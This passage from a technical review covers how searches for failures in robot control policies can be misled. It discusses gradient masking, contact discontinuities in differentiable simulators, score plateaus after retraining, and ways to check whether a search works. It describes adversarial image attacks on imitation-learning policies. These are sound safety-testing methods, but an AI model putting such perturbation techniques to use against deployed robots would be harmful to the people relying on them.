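xₙ = 1/2 − 1/(n + 2),

which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each repair raises w just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so w creeps towards 1/2. Every round repairs a real failure, yet all inputs between 1/2 and 1 still fail after any number of rounds. Robot searches also return bad scenarios without proving that they are the worst, so steady progress on found failures need not bring a policy close to meeting its specification.

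Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless loops in their experiments, even with verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample. With a falsifier, the risk is instead that the loop ends too early. The researchers used falsifiers only to save time, and ran a verifier once the falsifier found no more counterexamples. The verifier often found more, and several further repairs followed.

The clearest case involved ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft, scores five steering options and recommends the one with the lowest score. Under one safety rule, staying on course must never get the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Thirty-four of the networks break this rule, but a version of PGD with ten random starting points generally found no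 counterexamples. A developer who relied on this attack would have left most or all of the 34 networks unrepaired.

These networks had not been trained to resist PGD, so retraining cannot explain why the searches failed, and Boetius and colleagues do not give another explanation. Another falsifier, which uses global optimisation, found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier. Trying a different kind of search would therefore have quickly shown that the failed searches were missing counterexamples.

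### Repeated retraining for robots

Roy, Smolka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation*, repeatedly retrained a controller for seven simulated flying agents that should settle into a V. In each round they tested it from 10,000 random starting states. For each failed run, a slower controller that used information about the whole flock computed new manoeuvres from the run's first 35 states, and these were added to the training data. The success rate rose from 90.08% to 95.16% over four rounds of retraining and did not improve in the fifth. A controller trained on the same number of examples, without targeting failures, reached only 90.51%.

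The targeted examples helped, but the failure rate stopped falling at almost 5% of runs. Roy and colleagues found the failures by random sampling, so their results don't show how often an optimising search would have made the final controller fail.

Repeated retraining may work better for robots whose scenarios have few parameters. In a wrestling game, Gleave and colleagues' attack did much worse between four-legged robots, where the attacker controlled 15 of the numbers its opponent observed, than between humanoids, where it controlled 24. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple. In Go, the attackers' special strategies worked only on boards of 11 × 11 or larger. A robot scenario described by 25 numbers is far simpler than a game of Go, but a disturbance that changes at every time step may not be. Having few parameters also does not make a search reliable, since PGD missed failures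 in ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs.

Another advantage is that a robot often has no opponent that learns. Conditions such as a worn mould or a wet floor do not change in response to each repair. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little effort, and the defenders mostly kept their resistance to old attacks. If the developer knows which conditions the robot will meet, a few rounds may remove most of the failures that matter, even if others remain in Θ. This does not apply where someone may attack the robot deliberately, for example with printed patches.

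However, the failures may never run out. In Go, a human could have avoided the blunders that the attackers exploited, so a better defender could have too. But no controller can keep a robot upright if a push is too strong for its motors. If Θ includes such pushes, a developer will keep finding failures however good the policy becomes. Before retraining on a failure, the developer needs to check whether any other controller could have avoided it.

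## Where gradients break inside a policy and a simulator

A tester who can differentiate through the simulator can learn from one rollout how to change every scenario parameter. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several current simulators that compute the necessary derivatives, including Brax, DiffTaichi, NVIDIA's Warp/Newton and MJX, a version of MuJoCo. A search that uses these derivatives is vulnerable to gradient masking, and in a robot the gradient has to pass through much more than a neural network.

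### From the score back to the scenario

Let sₜ be the state of the robot and its surroundings at time step t. The sensors turn it into an observation oₜ = O(sₜ, θ), the policy chooses an action aₜ = π(oₜ), and the simulator computes the next state sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, θ). Suppose for simplicity that the score depends only on the final state. The search then works backwards from the end of the rollout. If gₜ is the derivative of the score with respect to sₜ, the chain rule gives

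gₜ = gₜ₊₁ · ( ∂F/∂sₜ + ∂F/∂aₜ · ∂π/∂oₜ · ∂O/∂sₜ ).

The left term in the brackets is the physics: a different state now leads to a different state next. The right term is the closed loop, in which a different state changes the observation, the observation changes the action, and the action changes the next state. *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of backward step to train policies. A tester wants the derivative with respect to the scenario instead, which adds up the influence of θ at every step:

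∇_θ J = Σₜ gₜ₊₁ · ( ∂F/∂θ + ∂F/∂aₜ · ∂π/∂oₜ · ∂O/∂θ ),

plus g₀ · ∂s₀/∂θ if the scenario also sets the starting state.

Lighting changes only the image, so the gradient of the score with respect to lighting passes entirely through the policy's derivative, ∂π/∂o. If the policy masks this derivative, the gradient shows no effect of lighting. Friction also acts directly through the simulator, so part of its gradient remains.

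All three forms of obfuscated gradients can appear along this chain.

| Link | What goes wrong | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Forces jump at contact, and collision tests switch between cases | Shattered |
| Policy with discrete action tokens | A small change in the image usually leaves the chosen token the same | Shattered |
| Policy that samples its actions | The gradient for one random draw may not suit the next | Stochastic |
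| Policy that refines an action in many steps | The derivatives of all the steps multiply | Vanishing or exploding |
| Long rollout | The factors in brackets multiply over time | Vanishing or exploding |

A product of derivatives can shrink or grow very quickly. In a rollout of 200 steps, less than a billionth of the gradient reaches the start if each step shrinks it by a tenth, and it grows by a factor of almost 200 million if each step enlarges it by a tenth.

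A diffusion policy has two of these problems. It turns random noise into a sequence of actions over, say, 100 denoising steps. If the robot carries out eight actions before its next observation, the policy runs 25 times in a 200-step rollout, and the gradient has to pass through 2,500 evaluations of the network.

The remedies from image classifiers apply to the policy's part of the chain, but contact in the simulator is harder to handle. When the policy chooses a token, a tester can use BPDA by replacing that choice, on the backward pass, with the probability-weighted average of the possible actions. When the policy samples its actions, the tester can use EOT.

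### Gradients at contact

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, add random noise to a robot's actions and compare two ways of estimating the gradient of the average result. They do this to train policies, but the argument carries over to a search that varies θ. Let w be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let the search try to lower the average score of nearby scenarios, E[J(π, θ + w)]. With N random draws, it can average the simulator's gradients,

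(1/N) Σ ∇_θ J(π, θ + wᵢ),

which is the first-order estimate. Or it can use nothing but scores,

(1/N) Σ [ J(π, θ + wᵢ) − J(π, θ) ] · wᵢ / σ²,

which is the zeroth-order estimate.

Suppose a plug scores 1 if it goes in and 0 if it jams, and it jams whenever its width exceeds some limit. The score is flat on both sides of the limit, so every sampled gradient is zero, and so is the first-order estimate, however many draws the search takes. Yet the average score falls as the plugs get wider. Because the sampled gradients are identical, their spread doesn't reveal the error. The zeroth-order estimate is right on average because it compares scores from both sides of the jump. EOT also averages gradients, so it can't repair the jump.

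Many simulators avoid true jumps by replacing them with steep ramps. The first-order estimate is then correct on average, but getting close to that average can take many draws. Suppose a gradient is 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, but a batch of 100 draws has about a 90% chance of containing only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It gets worse as the simulator models friction more realistically, because the ramp gets narrower.

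Stiff contact can also make gradients very large and noisy. In one of their tasks, a robot pushes one block against another, with the contact modeled as a spring. The first-order estimate worked better with a soft spring (stiffness 10) and the zeroth-order estimate with a stiff one (1,000). Chaotic motion has a similar effect. For a double pendulum, the first-order estimate became noisier than the zeroth-order one as the rollout got longer. The bound on the zeroth-order estimate's variance grows with the length of the rollout and the number of action dimensions, but it does not depend on how steep the simulator's derivatives are.

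Smoothing with noise helps a search leave flat regions and pass over small dips in the score, but it also changes the objective. In another task, a ball should hit a pivoting bar to transfer as much momentum as possible, and the best hit lies right beside a miss. The smoothed objective kept the optimiser at a safe distance from the miss. That distance is useful when designing a policy, but a tester is trying to find the miss. Averaging can hide a narrow failure among harmless scenarios, so the tester should check the unsmoothed score of every sampled scenario and record any failure.

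It is less clear how much of this matters in ordinary robot tasks. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed the bias in tasks built around jumps, such as throwing a ball at a wall. They had also expected bias in the pushing task with stiff contact, but the problem there turned out to be noise. Noise also seemed to be the main problem in three standard control tasks, even after they made contact 10 times stiffer for a four-legged robot and 50 times stiffer for a hopping one. In those three tasks, mixing both estimates, with more weight on the less noisy one at each time step, worked very well without checking for jumps.

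For the tasks with jumps, they devised a check that a falsifier could borrow. If the score is smooth enough to resemble a quadratic function around the current scenario, then

variance of the gradients ≈ 2 · (variance of the scores) / σ² − 2 · ‖average gradient‖².

In the plug example, with the current width exactly at the limit and σ = 1, half the draws score 1 and half score 0. The variance of the scores is 0.25, so the gradients should have a variance of 0.5, but their actual variance is zero. When the scores vary a lot and the gradients hardly vary, this suggests that the gradients have missed a jump, so the method falls back on the zeroth-order estimate.

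### Repairing the simulator's derivatives

Another approach is to correct the simulator. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a force that depends on the overlap. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) tossed simulated objects onto a hard surface and found that MJX's gradients fluctuated strongly at the default time step of 0.002 seconds, because the steps were too coarse to follow the brief contact. Most of the error disappeared when the simulator could shorten its steps automatically. For boxes, cylinders and capsules, some error remained because the collision detector switched between separate cases, so they replaced those switches with smooth functions.

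Whether this remedy works depends on how the simulator models contact. In a minimal simulation of a perfectly elastic bounce, the gradient had the wrong sign no matter how short the steps were.

Accurate gradients can still be useless. If a billiard ball misses another ball, the second ball's final position doesn't depend on the shot, so the derivative is correctly zero. Paulus and colleagues therefore add small artificial forces between bodies that are close but not touching. As in BPDA, the change applies only to the backward pass. On the forward pass, these forces would make a four-legged robot hover above the ground.

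One of their experiments resembles a scenario search because it adjusts the size of an object. They estimated the side length of a real 10 cm cube from recordings of it being tossed onto a table. When the search started from a guess of 6 cm or 14 cm and used ordinary MJX gradients, it stalled or made little progress. Adding the artificial forces fixed this. A tester who varied the size of a plug in the same way could easily mistake a stalled search for evidence that the policy is robust.

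Paulus and colleagues used gradients to plan movements. They kept the best plan from all iterations instead of the last one, because the cost did not fall steadily. Pintor and colleagues recommend the same for attacks on classifiers.

### Five ways to imitate a demonstration

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded demonstrations. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked the camera images of policies trained with five such methods:

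- Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts the action directly.
- LSTM-GMM remembers earlier observations and predicts a mixture of several probability distributions over actions.
- VQ-BET, a transformer, chooses from a codebook of discrete actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning gives every possible action an energy and looks for the lowest by repeated random sampling.
- Diffusion Policy removes noise from a random starting action.

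They used two attacks, each of which could change a pixel value by at most 16/256. PGD computes a new perturbation for each observation as the robot moves. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed beforehand from many observations and added to every image. The tasks included Lift, in which an arm picks up a cube, and the harder Push-T, in which it pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The table gives the success rates under attack.

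| Policy (Lift / Push-T) | Random noise | Best universal perturbation from another policy | Policy's own universal perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 96% / 60% | 82% / 14% | 0% / 10% | 48% / 8% |
| LSTM-GMM | 84% / 61% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| VQ-BET | 98% / 55% | 94% / 17% | 0% / 8% | 8% / 10% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 80% / 64% | 72% / 24% | 64% / 14% | 21% / 38% |
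| Diffusion Policy | 100% / 82% | 100% / 61% | 0% / 14% | 25% / 23% |

Patil and colleagues found that the implicit and diffusion policies were relatively resilient, and suggested that this was because the policies choose actions partly at random. If so, the randomness might be protecting the policies, or it might be making the attacker's gradients unreliable.

One warning sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, is absent here. On both tasks, perturbations computed on another policy were less effective against the implicit and diffusion policies than perturbations computed on the attacked policy itself. The only reversal in the table is one percentage point, for LSTM-GMM on Push-T. Diffusion Policy's own universal perturbation reduced its success rate from 100% to 0% on Lift, so its gradients were clearly good enough for that attack.

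The comparison between the two white-box attacks is more suspicious. PGD could add the universal perturbation to every image, so a working PGD attack should do at least as much damage. However, Diffusion Policy's success rate on Lift was 25% under PGD and 0% under the universal perturbation, and the implicit policy's success rate on Push-T was 38% under PGD and 14% under the universal perturbation. PGD was therefore missing harmful perturbations. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because PGD also did worse against vanilla behaviour cloning on Lift (48% success instead of 0%), and that policy doesn't sample its actions.

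A likelier explanation is that PGD is designed to make each action as wrong as possible on its own. Errors that point in different directions may partly cancel over a run, whereas a fixed pattern may push the arm the same way every time. The comparison is rough because the attacks may also have differed in whether they targeted a particular wrong action.

The losses also differed between policies. The attack raised the squared error of the action for vanilla behaviour cloning, lowered the likelihood of the correct action for LSTM-GMM, and raised the error in predicting the discrete codes for VQ-BET. The VQ-BET loss avoids the shattered gradient because the predicted probabilities change smoothly even where the chosen code doesn't. The researchers judged VQ-BET the most vulnerable of the five policies, so discrete actions need not prevent an attack that targets the right quantity.

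For the implicit policy, the untargeted attack raised the energy of the action the policy would normally choose. This loss is not consistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. A perturbation that adds 5 to the energy of every action raises the loss, but the policy still picks the same action. The targeted version compares the desired action's energy with those of sampled alternatives, so a constant added to every energy cancels out. The 64% on Lift may therefore partly reflect a poor objective.

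Unlike EOT, neither attack on these two policies, as described, averages gradients over several random draws at each step. This probably matters little for the untargeted attack on the implicit policy, because its loss depends on a single fixed action. The targeted attack does use several sets of sampled actions, one after another. The lack of averaging matters more for Diffusion Policy. PGD follows one denoising run from one random start and changes the image only during the last part of the run, which cut the attack's computation by 80%. The resulting perturbation may not work for the next random start. A universal perturbation is computed from many observations, so it is less likely to depend on one draw, which could be another reason it did more damage.

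Diffusion Policy's resilience may also have a cause unrelated to gradients. It withstood the universal perturbation better when Patil and colleagues let it carry out more actions before taking in a new camera image. They suggest that fewer errors build up because the policy receives fewer altered images. That would be real protection against this attack, although a robot that uses new images less often is also slower to correct its own mistakes.

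The data therefore don't show whether randomness masked any gradients. Rerunning PGD on Diffusion Policy with the gradient averaged over, say, 20 random starts would test this directly. If the policy's success rate on Lift fell well below 25%, the original gradients were too noisy. If it stayed near 25%, the problem would more likely be PGD's step-by-step objective.

The same doubt applies to randomised smoothing, a defence in the study that averages the policy's action over 100 copies of the image with random noise added. On Lift, it raised Diffusion Policy's success under PGD from 25% to 98%, and VQ-BET's from 8% to 66%. On Push-T, it hardly helped either policy. Patil and colleagues do not describe a version of PGD that averages its gradients over the added noise, so the 98% could fall considerably under an adaptive attack.

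### Falsifiers that follow gradients

Gradient-based falsifiers predate most of this work. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, tested control loops that contain a neural network. Robustness, the usual score, takes minima and maxima over a run and so has no derivative at some points. They instead find the moment t* at which the run comes closest to a violation, and the nearest point z* in the critical set. Then they minimise the squared distance

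½ ‖s(t*) − z*‖².

The search uses linear approximations of the system along the run to carry the derivative of this distance backwards in time, then adjusts the starting state and the input signal. It requires smooth activation functions but no knowledge of the network's architecture. Because the search is local, Yaghoubi and Fainekos combine it with random starting points or with simulated annealing, a global search method. In their case study, the search found violations where black-box methods failed.

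In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) searched for failures, repaired the system and searched again. One of their baselines was plain gradient descent, which alternately improved a set of scenarios and a set of designs. They then ran each final design on 100,000 random scenarios.

For a drone formation in wind and a power grid with failing lines, the repair seemed to have removed every failure when tested on scenarios found by gradient descent, but random tests showed a long tail of bad outcomes in both. Finding failures by random sampling where a gradient search finds none is another warning sign of masked gradients.

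Dawson and Fan's own method draws scenarios at random, with a probability proportional to

p₀(θ) · e^(cost of the run),

where p₀ is how likely the scenario is in practice. One version follows the gradient and adds noise to each step, and the other uses noise alone. Both predicted the worst outcomes of the final design accurately. The false success of plain gradient descent therefore came at least partly from searching locally, and gradients did no harm once the search could move away from a local optimum. They helped, in fact: the version with gradients needed fewer than half as many iterations in several tasks, though each took two to three times as long to compute. Dawson and Fan note that the smoothness their convergence proof assumes does not hold for rigid contact.

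When a system provides no derivatives, a falsifier can learn a differentiable model of it. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) fit a neural network to recorded runs, turn it into explicit formulas and compute the input that should cause the worst violation. They try that input on the real system. If it causes no violation, they add the run to the training data and refit the model. On benchmarks from the yearly falsification competition, this method took orders of magnitude fewer runs than searches that do not model the system's dynamics.

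Such a search never uses the policy's own gradients, so masking in the policy can't mislead it directly. The search resembles an attack transferred from another network. But the tester has to fit a new model after retraining, since a model fitted to the loop with π may predict the loop with π′ badly.

### What retraining can add

Most of these obstacles exist before any retraining. Retraining changes the policy π but not the simulator, so any jumps at contact remain. If a gradient search failed on the old policy because of those jumps, its failure on the new policy is not evidence that retraining fixed anything.

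Retraining can mask the policy's own derivative, ∂π/∂o, as it did in classifiers. It can also change the simulator's part of the gradient by changing where the robot goes. Suppose the old policy dragged the plug across the rim of the socket, and the new one lifts it clear. The derivative of the score with respect to the rim's friction is now zero, so a gradient search won't vary the friction. Yet a rough rim may still jam the plug if a push knocks the arm off course.

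To tell these effects apart, a tester can first run both policies on the same recorded observations. The tester then perturbs the observations and, for each policy, compares the change in action that the gradient predicts with the actual change. These perturbations should be as large as the steps a search would take, because a gradient can be exact at one point and misleading a short distance away, as in single-step adversarial training. If a mismatch appears only in π′, retraining added it.

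The next step is to compare the gradient of the whole rollout with measured differences in the score. If the two disagree for both policies even though each policy's own derivatives are sound, the likely cause is contact or the length of the rollout. If they disagree only for π′, the new policy may have moved the robot into states where the simulator's gradients are poor.

None of the robot studies described here made these comparisons before and after retraining. Dawson and Fan tested the best design from each round on 100 random scenarios, which shows whether the repairs worked but not whether they made the gradients less reliable. Patil and colleagues did not retrain their policies on the attacks. It is therefore an open question whether retraining on found failures masks gradients in robot policies, although Boytsov and colleagues showed that very little training can mask them in an image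 classifier.

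## How retraining can blind a search that uses no gradients

Gradient masking does not affect evolutionary search, Bayesian optimisation or learned adversaries, but these methods work only if scenarios close to a failure score lower than scenarios far from it. Retraining can remove these near misses without removing the failure, and the scores then no longer guide the search towards it.

### A slope that becomes a pit

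Suppose a scenario has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, such as the width of a plug on some scale, and a score below zero counts as a failure. Before retraining, the score is

J(π, θ) = |θ − 0.7| − 0.1.

The policy fails between 0.6 and 0.8, a fifth of the range, and everywhere else the score decreases towards that region. If an evolutionary search starts at 0.1, the score there is 0.5. A mutation to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.4, so the search keeps it. Repeating this step leads the search to a failure from any starting point.

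After retraining, the score is

J(π′, θ) = −0.1 if θ lies between 0.70 and 0.71, and 0.3 otherwise.

The policy has improved twentyfold, because it now fails in 1% of scenarios instead of 20%. But a scenario at 0.699 has the same score as one at 0.1, so a search can only hit the pit by chance. The probability that 100 random samples all miss it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If a policy fails in one scenario out of a hundred, more than a third of tests with 100 random samples would show no failures. Before retraining, 100 samples would almost always have included a failure.

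The pit's small size only partly explains why the search misses it. If the score after retraining were |θ − 0.7| − 0.005, the policy would also fail in 1% of scenarios, but a search that kept narrowing the interval around its lowest score would find a failure in about a dozen runs. The same search can therefore find failures in one policy and miss them in another that fails equally often.

Different kinds of search fail on the plateau in different ways. An evolutionary search, for example, has to choose survivors among scenarios with the same score, so it moves without direction. If its mutations are small, it may stay near its starting point for all 100 runs and do worse than random sampling.

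The cross-entropy method refits its sampling distribution to the k best scenarios of each round. When all scores are equal, those k are chosen arbitrarily, and a normal distribution fitted to them by maximum likelihood has on average only (k − 1)/k of the previous variance. With k = 10, about 12% of the original variance is left after 20 rounds. A tester could easily mistake this narrowing around an arbitrary point for convergence.

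The statistical model in Bayesian optimisation is usually a Gaussian process, which also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then picks scenarios that look promising or lie in unexplored areas (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*). On the plateau every prediction is 0.3, so only the uncertainty matters and the samples spread out evenly. With one parameter, 100 runs spaced 0.01 apart would hit the pit. But with 25 parameters, trying every combination of just one high and one low value for each would take 2²⁵ runs, or about 34 million.

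A learned adversary gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from until it happens to cause a failure.

The example is extreme, but the mechanism is plausible. Training on failures and similar cases can teach a policy to pass the similar cases by a wide margin, and nothing in the training makes the score decline gradually near the failures that remain. Elimelech and colleagues note that finding a counterexample is especially hard when the controller is well trained. The robot studies described so far do not compare the shape of the score before and after retraining, so it is unclear how often near misses disappear in practice.

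### Scores that stop varying

A score can also become flat because it has too few possible values. A pass-or-fail score always has plateaus. A success rate has more possible values, but it can become flat too. Goel and colleagues' search ranked plug shapes by their success rate over 128 simulated insertions, which varied enough to guide the search against the original policy. If a retrained policy inserts almost every shape 128 times out of 128, a shape with 2 mm of clearance scores the same as one with 0.1 mm.

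The tester can switch to a score that still varies after the success rate reaches 100%, such as the smallest clearance or the largest contact force during the insertion. The tilt and shaking terms in the quadruped adversary's reward served the same purpose.

### One condition hidden behind another

Many testers write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The formula determines how to calculate the robustness score. Each basic condition has a margin, which is negative when the system violates the condition. An "and" takes the minimum of two margins, and an "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "at some point" takes the maximum.

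Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, show how these rules can hide information. Their example requires that for 30 seconds, whenever a car's engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), its speed must exceed 20. In other words, either the engine stays at or below 4,000 rpm or the car goes faster than 20, so

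J = min over t of max(4000 − rpm(t), speed(t) − 20).

At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 60, the margins are 1,000 and 40, so the score is the larger one, 1,000. Slowing the car to 25 nearly violates the second condition, but the score stays at 1,000. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes this worse, because the first margin becomes 60,000. Researchers call this the scale problem.

With "and", the score is the smaller of the two margins, so the larger one has no effect on it. Suppose a plug must end up within 0.002 m of its target and the contact force must stay below 20 N. If the plug is 0.001 m off, the position margin is 0.001, and the force doesn't affect the score until it is within 0.001 N of its limit.

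Retraining can change which condition the score hides. Suppose an arm must either press with less than 20 N or move slower than 0.05 m/s, and the score is the larger of the two margins. The old policy often pressed with 25 N, which made the force margin −5, so the score depended on the speed. The retrained policy presses with 12 N, which makes the force margin 8, so speed no longer affects the score unless a scenario raises the force to almost 20 N. Below that force, the score can still guide the search toward harder pressing but not toward faster motion, and a failure requires both.

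An obvious remedy is to divide each margin by its typical range. Those ranges have to come from the retrained policy, since it may press or move quite differently from the old one. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins at all. Their search picks one condition at a time and tries to lower only its margin. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to work out which of several slot machines pays best. The reward for choosing a condition is

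(first margin − latest margin) / first margin,

so a fall from 1,000 to 500 rpm counts as much as a fall in the speed margin from 40 to 20. For an "or", the search measures one condition only at moments when the car already violates the other, because a failure needs both violations at once. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied outputs by factors between 0.01 and 1,000, the method's performance hardly changed.

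Smoothing the score does not solve the scale problem. Kötz and colleagues make robustness differentiable by replacing the minimum of m margins a₁ to aₘ with

−(1/k) · log( Σ e^(−k·aᵢ) ),

and the maximum with a similar expression. Every margin now has some influence, but next to a margin of 1,000, the influence of one of 40 on the smoothed maximum is practically zero. The approximation also has errors of its own. With k = 2, the value they use, 100 moments that each have a safe margin of 1 produce a smoothed minimum of −1.3, which looks like a violation. A smoothed maximum errs in the other direction and can make a real failure look safe, so a tester should compute the exact score of every run as well.

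Requirements on the scenarios can add another "or". For instance, a tester may want to rule out inputs in which the driver presses throttle and brake together. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020) compare several ways of doing this in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*. The simplest changes the specification to "if the input is realistic, the system is safe", which takes the maximum of two different kinds of margin. A lexicographic score instead puts realism first and counts safety only once the input is realistic. But it sorts each quantity into B levels, so with B = 10, an improvement of less than about a tenth of the range may not change the score. None of their approaches was best in every case, although the lexicographic ones did better on average.

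### Searches that start from the old policy

After retraining, a new search can reuse the last search's statistical model of the score, sampling distribution or trained adversary. This saves runs if the remaining failures lie where the old ones did. In the worked example, this reuse would direct the new search to the region between 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives the probability of missing a pit of width 0.01 with 100 random runs.

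| Where the runs go | Pit inside the old failure region | Pit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 37% | 37% |
| Old failure region only | 0.6% | 100% |
| Half of the runs in each | 5% | 61% |

Splitting the runs makes it possible to find a failure that has moved, though at this budget the search is still likely to miss it.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested this kind of reuse by training adversaries against successive versions of a system in two settings. In the first, the adversary tried to collide with an agent crossing a grid. In the second, a pedestrian crossed in front of a car with a blind spot. Each setting had one series of versions that improved over time and another whose versions were about equally good but behaved differently. In the improving car series, the blind spot shrank from 30° to 6° over ten versions.

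Adversaries that reused the previous solution started well ahead of new ones in all four series. But when Corso and Kochenderfer then trained only the last layer of the old network, the adversary failed to match one trained from scratch in three of the four. In the improving series, the head start shrank with later versions, probably because these were harder to attack. An early lead is therefore a poor reason to trust a reused adversary, although fine-tuning more than the last layer might have worked better.

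Their better method kept the old solutions and added a new one. It estimates the value of each disturbance in state s as

Q(s) = w₀(s) · Q_new(s) + w₁(s) · Q₁(s) + … + wₙ(s) · Qₙ(s),

where Q₁ to Qₙ come from earlier versions, Q_new starts from scratch, and the weights, which are also learned, add up to 1. If the old solutions mislead in some state, training can shift the weight to the new one. This improved the final adversaries, and in some of the improving car's versions it cut the number of training steps by more than a factor of ten. In the grid with equally good versions, however, the basic method needed more steps than starting afresh. Corso and Kochenderfer had to add learned transformations of the old solutions to fix that.

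Models of the system itself can become outdated in the same way. Kötz and colleagues found that their model may be inaccurate where it lacks data, and they retrain it from scratch every round to keep it from staying biased towards the earliest runs. They do this even though the system under test never changes, so the case for a new model is stronger after the policy has been retrained.

Shahrooei and colleagues' method for combining a cheap simulator with an accurate one suggests a compromise. It assumes that

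accurate score = η · cheap score + gap,

and estimates both η and the gap from data. A tester could put the old policy's scores in place of the cheap simulator's. In the worked example, η would come out close to zero, a sign that the old scores no longer predict the new ones.

### Repaired failures as decoys

Retraining may raise the lowest scores just above the failure threshold and leave the valley around them. Suppose that

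J(π′, θ) = min( |θ − 0.7| + 0.05, 3 · |θ − 0.2| − 0.1 ).

The scenario at 0.7, where the old policy failed, now passes with a score of 0.05, but the retrained policy fails in a narrower valley around 0.2. A search that only moves downhill finds this failure if it starts below about 0.36. From anywhere else, it ends up at 0.7 and reports a pass, so a tester who starts from the old policy's worst scenario will always miss the failure.

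Restarts from random points work well here. The probability of a miss is 64% with one start, about 11% with five and about 1% with ten. Restarts do little for the pit in the first example, where their only benefit is the extra scenarios they sample. They also have to differ enough to escape the kind of local minimum that probably trapped some of the Go attackers.

### Random search as a baseline

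The 2026 falsification competition used random search as a baseline. The table covers four of the tasks that Khandait and colleagues report for a fixed input format. It gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials.

| Violation to find | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last two of five cars drift more than 40 apart | 10 (16) | 10 (5) | 10 (39) | 10 (18) |
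| A car reaches a speed of 50 within 8 seconds while its engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) |
| For 30 seconds, the last two cars never keep a gap of at least 8 for long enough | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | 1 |
| A levitating magnet settles wrongly | 8 (457) | No result | 0 | 10 (144) |

CRLFal trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step depends on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, whereas most tools score only the whole run. ForeSee was built to deal with the scale problem and searches the parts of the formula to choose which margins to lower. Ψ-TaLiRo used Bayesian optimisation.

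No tool was best on every task. Random search was faster than ForeSee on the easiest task and found the magnet's failure, which ForeSee never found, in eight trials. It also did better than Ψ-TaLiRo on the second task. That comparison is unfair because Ψ-TaLiRo had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the same car, but ARIsTEO, another optimising tool, did not have to share its simulations and still succeeded in only four trials. The scale problem is a likely reason, because the requirement combines engine speed and road speed. Random search avoids this problem because it ignores the score when choosing its next scenario.

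On the third task, by contrast, random search found nothing in ten trials, while CRLFal succeeded in eight with at most 100 simulations per trial. A richer score may explain that success, although the tools differ in too many ways to be sure. Random search alone would have missed the failure on the third task, and ForeSee alone would have missed the magnet's failure. Running searches from different families protects against both errors, and including random search adds little work.

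The input format also affects whether a search succeeds. In another task, the search must make a car shift into fourth gear and leave it again too soon. When the tester could choose the format, random search succeeded in three of ten trials, after 932 simulations on average. With the fixed format, it succeeded in all ten, after about 48. If a tester uses different formats to describe the scenarios for π and π′, a change in the search's success may be due to the format rather than retraining.

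The steam condenser does have a failure, although no search reported in 2026 found one. According to *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a tool called FReaK found a failure in all ten of its trials in 2025, after about 45 simulations on average. It did so in the version that lets tools choose the input format freely, where the other tools that tried found nothing. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

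A search may also need more runs. Half of ForeSee's eight successes on the third task took at least 493 simulations, so a tester who stopped at 400 would have missed four or more of them. As with attacks on classifiers, the tester can plot success against budget, using the share of repeated searches that have found a failure by a given number of simulations. If the curve is still rising at the end, the budget is too small.

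Plotting the lowest score so far is less reliable. In the pit example, that curve stays at 0.3 until a sample hits the pit, so a flat line can mean either that the search has finished or that it has had no guidance. If no repetition finds a failure, the success curve is also flat, at zero, and the tester then needs a failure that is known to exist.

### Planting a failure

A search that worked against the old policy may not work against the new one. Similarly, according to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a policy's abilities may carry over to new conditions even when the evidence that it is safe does not.

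In simulation the tester sets θ, which makes it possible to plant failures. A small wrapper can run the retrained policy in most scenarios but switch to the old one in a chosen region R, where the old one fails:

test policy = π if θ lies in R, and π′ otherwise.

The tester runs the complete search against this combination, repeats it with different regions, and estimates the search's detection rate, d, as the fraction of runs that find the planted failure. In the pit example, 100 random samples would find a planted region of width 0.01 in about 63% of attempts, so the tester would know not to rely much on a single search that finds nothing.

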